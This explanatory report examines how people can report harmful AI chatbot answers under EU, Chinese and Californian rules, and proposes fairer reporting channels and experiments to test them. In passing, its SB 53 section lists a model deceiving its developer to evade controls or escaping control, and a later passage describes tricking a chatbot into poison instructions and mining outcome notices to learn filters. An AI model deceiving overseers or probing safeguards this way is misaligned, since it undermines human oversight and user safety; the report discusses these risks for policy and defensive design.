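The AI Act, adopted by the EU in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves, so a complaint does not depend on who provided the content. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures for handling it, but Article 85 itself does not guarantee an acknowledgement, a deadline or a reply. The complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and a single wrong answer about painkillers will rarely be one.

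The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the Commission responsible for AI systems that qualify as very large search engines. The Commission's AI Office also supervises most systems built on their developer's own model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office should say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. Article 85 of the Act doesn't entitle the person whose complaint prompted the request to a similar answer.

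Two other rights in the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) do little for chatbot users. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as rejecting a job application. A chatbot's bad advice is not a decision of this kind. Article 89 lets companies complain about the general-purpose models behind chatbots, but only if they build their own products on those models.

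The July amendments also prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct "observed or reported misuse". Breaking the ban can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. A company that ignored reports like those about Grok could find it harder to defend its safeguards, so a report of this type of harm can have legal consequences even if the user never receives a reply.

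Developers can also sign a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional, and the European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories agree to give users and others clear channels for reporting serious incidents. They must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A user could supply the information for all these reports without being entitled to see any of them.

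### China's rule on complaints

China's rule avoids the two main gaps in the Digital Services Act because it applies whether or not the company hosts the answer, and it does not limit complaints to illegal content. The rule is Article 15 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to provide convenient ways to complain or report, publish their procedure and how long they take to respond, handle complaints promptly, and tell people the result.

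But each company chooses its own time limit, and Article 15 does not mention reasons, human reviewers or appeals. A company could comply by publishing a 30-day limit and then sending one sentence saying it had found no problem.

The rule also has purposes beyond protecting users. The same measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so people can use these channels to report political speech as well as dangerous advice. The two surveys of Chinese social media users cannot show whether the rule encourages reporting, because they took place before 2023 and concerned other people's comments.

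### Public reports in California

California's SB 53 lets members of the public report AI incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only very serious ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
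- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

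If a chatbot persuaded one person to stop taking medication, the incident would probably fit none of these definitions, even if the person died. Most users could not observe the other incidents, since theft of model weights and deception of developers happen inside companies.

People who report an incident have few rights. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Its annual summary, due from January 2027, will cover only the incidents it has reviewed. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. The state's submission page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offers confidentiality but does not promise a reply.

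SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish, with each new model they release, a way for people to contact them, but it does not require the developers to answer.

### What employees are owed

Employees who report dangers have much stronger rights under SB 53. AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let certain employees report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee at least once a month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and senior officers, except any the employee has accused.

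The law also bans retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules address both fear of retaliation and the belief that reporting is futile, which whistleblowing research links to silence. They cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they extend an older California law that protects employees in all industries.

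There are good reasons to treat employees differently from users. Employees risk their jobs by reporting, can see things that users can't, and are few enough that a company can investigate each report. A company with hundreds of millions of users could not easily send monthly updates to everyone who reports a bad answer.

Having a large number of users does not justify leaving reports unanswered. Reddit has 57.2 million monthly users in the EU and must still acknowledge and decide on every report of illegal content that includes contact details. AI companies could do the same for reports of serious harm without investigating every thumbs-down.

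The table compares what each law or code guarantees to the person who reports.

| Rule | Acknowledgement | Outcome notice | Time limit | Human reviewer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 16: illegal content on hosting services | Yes | Decision, but not necessarily reasons | "Without undue delay" | No, but the company must disclose automation | The notice must explain any options |
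| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21: complaints to online platforms | Not specified | Yes, with reasons | "Without undue delay"; usually 90 days for the outside body | Qualified staff must supervise | Yes, internal and then external, but not binding |
| Digital Services Act: extra duties of very large search engines | No | No | No | No | Only a summary of existing remedies |
| EU AI Act, Article 85: complaints to authorities | No | No | No | No | No |
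| EU code of practice: serious incidents | No | Only to authorities | Only for reports to authorities | No | No |
| China, Article 15: complaints about generative AI | Not specified | Yes, but not necessarily reasons | Each company publishes its own | No | No |
| California SB 53: reports from the public | No | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 53: internal reports from certain employees | Not specified | Updates on the investigation and any action | Monthly updates | Not specified | No |

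## What would a fairer channel change, and how could that be tested?

AI companies are free to give users more than the law requires. Researchers have proposed that companies tell people what happened to their reports, give them more control over the evidence, look for patterns across many reports, and publish figures on the harm their models cause. There is little evidence yet on whether these changes would lead people to report harmful outputs more often, but a large company could run an experiment to find out.

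### Telling users what happened

A company could give each report a reference number, show the user whether the report is waiting, under review or closed, and send them the decision and the reasons for it. This would mainly improve transparency. It would also improve correctability if the user could reply with something the reviewer had missed.

One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether software or people make the decisions at each stage. Another disliked having to check a separate page on Facebook and wanted a notification that led straight to the update. According to Blizzard Watch (2017), the video game Overwatch began notifying players during the game in 2017 if one of their reports led to action against another player. But if a company only announces successes, people whose reports don't lead to action hear nothing.

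Acknowledgements can also confuse people. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers using safety settings, two participants reported something on Snapchat and were surprised that they could still see it. One had expected reporting to remove it, as blocking did. A reported chatbot answer usually stays on the screen too, so an acknowledgement should explain what the company can and can't change.

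Evidence from other fields suggests that replies can encourage people to report again. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month study at a company where employees could report suspicious emails with a button. Some employees always learned the result, while others heard back only if the email was harmless. Employees who learned that they had correctly spotted a malicious email reported more emails than the rest. However, people who report many emails are more likely to be right at least once, so they were also more likely to receive this feedback. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the replies.

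A small Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning doctors who reported drug side effects to receive either the usual reply or one with extra information about the drug. Of the 49 doctors who got the fuller reply, 39% reported more than once, compared with 22% of the 66 who got the usual one. The extra information may have helped the doctors in their work, so the trial does not show that they were responding to fairer treatment.

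### Giving users control over the evidence

Thibaut and Walker's comparison of legal systems has inspired a more ambitious proposal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, interviewed five moderators and seven users of Discord, a chat service whose communities mostly moderate themselves. They concluded that moderators behave like inquisitorial judges because they gather the evidence and decide whom to question, sometimes without the consent of the person who made the report.

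Wang and colleagues recommend adding some features of the adversary system. Reporting users would choose which messages to share and could black out private details. A moderator who needed to see a hidden message would have to explain why. The user could refuse, but the moderator might then dismiss the report.

Under such a system, the woman who reported the advice about ibuprofen could share her messages about warfarin and back pain but hide an earlier one about her divorce. She would have more of a say and give up less privacy. Her evidence would also be easier to check than a Discord screenshot, which a user can forge, because the AI company usually has its own copy of the conversation.

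Users could abuse this control, for example by hiding a message in which they had asked for bad advice to put in a novel. Reviewers could ask to see more, but each exchange takes staff time. Wang and colleagues accept that this would be difficult for platforms that rely on one-step forms. They have not tested whether their design works or seems fairer.

The design also assumes that the platform is neutral between two users, but an AI company reviewing its own model is not neutral. An independent body, like those that hear complaints about platforms in the EU, would fit the adversary model better but cost more.

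Wang and colleagues also suggest that moderators treat earlier decisions as precedents. An AI company could publish short summaries of its decisions, which would give users their first real evidence of whether it treats similar reports alike. The summaries would have to leave out details that could identify the people involved.

### Looking for patterns across reports

Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people describe their experiences with one AI system, an organisation analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain patterns lead to action.

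They give the example of a hospital where staff used an AI tool to write notes on medical appointments. Clinicians' comments, taken together, suggested that the tool tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients had to take on a schedule. The hospital could pass this on to the developer and warn its staff, although it did not control the software.

This approach mainly serves accuracy. It could also improve consistency if the company decided in advance which patterns would require action, such as a doubling in the rate of reports about overdoses. Dai and some of the same colleagues developed a statistical test for discrimination in decisions such as whether to approve a bank loan. As reports come in, the test repeatedly checks whether one group seems to suffer more harm, while limiting the risk of a false alarm.

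An organisation that pools reports can still respond to the people who send them. Dai and colleagues suggest that it could announce the problems it finds and contact those who reported them. It could also publish interim results, which might encourage others with the same problem to report it.

Choosing who runs the system involves a trade-off. An AI company knows when it updated its model and can reverse the update, but it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. An independent group can pressure the company through the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people report and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

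Some faults affect several companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a form, described in *FLARE-AI*, that can send one report to several developers, safety organisations and databases, though an ordinary user might not know which companies to choose. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which required between 4 and 20 answers, and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. They have tested early versions of the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it increases reporting.

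### Publishing figures on harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies should publish transparency reports as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain its detection method, estimate how often the harm occurs, and assess how well its safeguards work. The reports would cover people using AI to harm others, users relying on false information, and harmful content that nobody asked for.

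The company could check a sample of conversations rather than all of them. For example, it could use software to find conversations about medicine and have experts check the answers. Publishing the figures after each update would make the company more transparent and could show whether a model had become more dangerous. But these figures would not show how the company treats users' complaints, so it would also have to publish how many reports it received, how many it upheld, how long it took to handle them and what it changed.

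Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost of experts, the risk to their reputations and the loss of information to competitors. They reply that companies already employ people to judge answers, that secrecy will damage reputations once the public values openness, and that consumers would benefit from more competition. Their answer on reputation is the least convincing, because a company that searches carefully for harm will find more of it and may look worse than a rival that barely searches. Companies would therefore need shared definitions and methods, and probably a legal requirement.

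### Evasion, effort and the cost of replies

Detailed explanations could help people get around safeguards. Someone might trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, then report the answer to learn from the outcome notice what the company's filter looks for. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of reports could attract people who want to exploit faults companies have not yet fixed.

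A company can reduce this risk by explaining which standard it applied without describing how it detects violations, and by withholding technical details until it has fixed the fault. The risk also depends on the subject. For example, a full explanation of why ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin would help patients and be of little use to an attacker.

Written explanations take effort, as participants in Shim and Jhaver's experiment found when the flagging form included a text box. The box could be optional, as in eBay's prototype, and the form could show questions only when they are relevant. FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions, but people with more time or knowledge can fill in up to 30 fields. However, when questions are optional, confident writers may give reviewers a fuller picture than people who find writing difficult.

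Individual replies are expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that regulators also need staff to investigate reports of harm, but that clear criteria for what to report can reduce the work. Software can reduce it too. In the phishing study, software handled more than 90% of the real emails that employees reported. Staff had to decide only about 1.5 cases a day, though 21,000 people at the company had the reporting button. Dangerous medical advice is harder to recognise than a malicious email, so an AI company would need more people.

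It could also investigate similar reports together and send everyone the same notice. For example, it could write, "You were one of 140 people who reported our advice on painkillers and blood thinners. A pharmacist agreed that it was dangerous, and we changed the model on May 3. It may still occasionally make this mistake." This would cost much less than 140 separate investigations, and users would learn more from it than from most personal thank-you messages.

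Automated replies could make users think someone has listened when their reports have had no influence. If users later notice that nothing changes, the frustration effect could follow. The best answer to this objection is to automate only the delivery of decisions that have actually been made. If a company does not plan to review a report individually, it should say so in the acknowledgement and explain that it looks for patterns instead.

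### Reporting for the first time and reporting again

Most of these proposals change what happens after someone submits a report, so they can directly affect only the next one. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, offer a simple model of the decision:

R = P × B − C

The expected reward from reporting is the probability that the report will achieve something, multiplied by the benefit if it does, minus the time and effort it takes. People report if the result is positive. Suppose a user would give 20 minutes of their time to get a dangerous answer fixed, thinks a report has a 10% chance of success, and needs 3 minutes to file it. The expected reward is 0.1 × 20 − 3, or −1, so they don't report. They would report if they thought the chance was 25% (a reward of 2), or if the form took only one minute (a reward of 1).

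Fairness can affect whether users report harmful outputs. Users who trust the reviewers to be accurate and impartial will expect a valid report to be more likely to succeed. Protecting their privacy makes reporting less risky. If people value being heard for its own sake, they also benefit from having a say, whatever the result.

Sjoberg and colleagues examined the model using records from FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken street lights and similar problems to local councils. They looked at whether someone had marked a user's first problem as fixed within 35 days, and whether the user then reported another problem within a year. They estimated that 18.2% of users reported again if the first problem was marked as fixed in that time, and 11.6% if it wasn't.

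The analysis excluded people who had marked their own problems as fixed, since these users were probably keener than others. Councils may still have responded better to well-written reports from committed people, so the difference may not be causal. It also concerns the result, not the fairness of the procedure. FixMyStreet users could see a repaired street light without waiting for an outcome notice.

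First-time and repeat reporters should therefore respond to different things. Someone who has never reported an output can judge the channel only by the form, the company's reputation and other people's stories, while someone who has reported before also knows how the company treated them. The table gives some predictions.

| Change | Effect on people who have never reported | Effect on people who have reported |
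|---|---|---|
| The company publishes how it reviews reports | A small increase, since few people read such pages | Little effect, because their own experience is more informative |
| The company announces that a report led to a repair | An increase only if they hear about it | The largest increase |
| The company rejects a report and explains why | Little effect | More repeat reports than after silence, and fewer mistaken ones |
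| The company sends thanks but never mentions a result | Little effect at first | A decline, especially among frequent reporters |

### An experiment on people who have already reported

A company could test the predictions about repeat users by randomly assigning people to different replies when they first report a harmful output. Each person would stay in the same group throughout.

| Group | On the day of the report | Within 30 days |
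|---|---|---|
| Bare acknowledgement | Confirmation that the report arrived | A reminder of how to report problems |
| Explanation of review | The same confirmation, plus who reviews reports, what standard they apply and how long they take | The same reminder |
| Outcome notice | The same confirmation | The decision and the reasons for it, plus the same reminder |

Everyone needs to get the reminder because a second message could encourage reporting just by reminding people of the form. Many FixMyStreet users updated their reports soon after the site sent an automatic email at 28 days. The company would start counting repeat reports on day 31, when everyone had received their messages, and continue for six months. It would count only reports about a new output, so that people following up on their original complaint were not counted as willing to report again.

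Reviewers should not know which group a user is in, so that the message the user receives cannot affect the decision. Researchers could then compare users whose reports were rejected in one group with similar users in another. If those given reasons reported again more often than those who heard nothing, a more favourable outcome could not explain the difference. If only users who learned that their report had succeeded reported again, that would suggest people care mainly about whether reporting works.

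Independent experts could measure quality by checking whether each new report describes a real problem in enough detail to investigate. Researchers should count the useful reports from everyone in each group, including people who sent none. If they compared only the average quality of repeat reports, a notice that drove away everyone except a few expert users would look like a success.

Some people should not be part of the experiment. Under EU law, many people who report illegal content are already entitled to a decision, and a company should not delay help for someone in immediate danger to preserve a comparison group.

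### How many people it would take

Suppose 5% of users who receive a bare acknowledgement report again, and the company wants to detect a rise to 6%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94] ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)²

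The test would need roughly 8,200 people per group, or 24,600 in total. Comparing every pair of the three groups takes three comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold would raise the requirement to about 10,900 people per group.

Detecting a bigger effect would take far fewer people. If an outcome notice raised repeat reporting from 11.6% to 18.2%, as a repair may have done on FixMyStreet, about 450 people per group would be enough. But a company that planned for such a large effect could easily miss a smaller, worthwhile one. If researchers wanted to study only rejected reports, and the company rejected 70% of reports, they would have to recruit about 11,700 people per group to get 8,200 whose reports were rejected.

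Recruiting enough people could be difficult. At Gemini's 2023–24 rate of about 23 reports of dangerous content a month, recruiting 24,600 people for an experiment would take nearly 90 years. A company would have to include many kinds of harm, make its reporting channel easier to find, or work with other companies.

The number of people is not an obstacle in itself. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised experiments with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. The experiments tested hiding offensive content, not replying to reports, but they show that a company and researchers can run experiments this large in a working product.

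### An experiment on everyone else

The first experiment would include only people who have already found the form and decided to use it. It would miss people who distrust the company, worry about their privacy or don't know that they can report an output. Better replies might bring back existing reporters without attracting anyone new.

A second experiment should therefore vary what all users see before they have anything to report. One group might see a short note beside the thumbs-down button on where to report harmful answers. Another would see the same note with a sentence about who reviews reports and how. A third would see the note with recent results, such as how many reports the company upheld and what it changed. Because all three groups learn where to report, any difference between them would come from the added information.

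Swedish researchers have tried something similar with health workers. In *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011) randomly divided 151 clinics into two groups and sent one group three letters in a year. Each letter described a case of a drug side effect and explained what to report and how. The clinics that were sent letters submitted 79 reports and the others submitted 52, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. But they submitted significantly more of the reports that regulators most wanted, about reactions that were serious, unexpected or linked to new drugs (37 against 15).

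The study had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference in total reports, so it does not show that the letters failed to increase reporting. Information also spread between the groups. In the clinics that were not supposed to receive the letters, 19% of the staff who answered a questionnaire said they had received one. AI users could similarly spread information by posting screenshots, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect.

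The second experiment would need far more people than the first because most users never report anything. If 0.10% of users report an output in a given month, a company would need about 430,000 people per group to detect a rise to 0.12%. That is still a small share of the users of the most popular chatbots.

### When more reports are not better

A rise in reports could mean that people are more willing to complain, that more people are using the product, or that the product has become more harmful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating people's exposure to AI systems separately from the harm, because a higher raw count can come from either a more dangerous system or a more widely used one. Random assignment solves this problem within an experiment, since all groups should use the product and encounter harm at similar rates, but it does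 not help anyone who compares one company's published total with another's.

Extra reports can also be wrong. Of the 7,191 real emails that employees reported in the phishing study, 5,902 were harmless messages, spam or unwanted newsletters. The company could tolerate this because software removed most of these reports before they reached staff, and because it would rather employees be cautious than stay silent. If an AI company has no reliable way to sort reports, false alarms could delay its response to someone in serious trouble. Johansson and colleagues similarly warn that reports of well-known, minor side effects can make new dangers harder to detect.

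Duplicate reports are more useful than false alarms. A hundred independent reports of the same answer show that a problem is common, even though the last 99 may add nothing about what went wrong. But a hundred reports from one person or an organised campaign can also make a problem look common. Most FixMyStreet users sent only one report, but one sent 2,108, all of them genuine according to the charity that runs the site. A company should count the people affected as well as the reports, and check whether many similar reports came from connected accounts.

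Unequal participation is harder to notice because there is no record of the reports people don't make. In the phishing study, researchers sent simulated malicious emails to employees throughout the company. Frequent computer users reported 22% of the emails they received, compared with about 10% for infrequent users and 8% for people who used computers only for specialised tasks.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 500 confident English speakers and 1,000 people who speak little English. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second report it, the company receives 100 reports from the first group and 50 from the second. It might conclude that the problem is bigger among English speakers, although twice as many people in the other group received the advice. A fairer form could make the reports even more misleading if it mainly encouraged people who were already comfortable complaining.

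Dai and colleagues suggest either stating assumptions about how much reporting rates differ or collecting other evidence to estimate those rates. An AI company could check random samples of conversations in different languages, with suitable privacy protections, and compare the harm it finds with the harm people report. If the gap is widest among people who speak little English, translating the form may help more than adding another text box.
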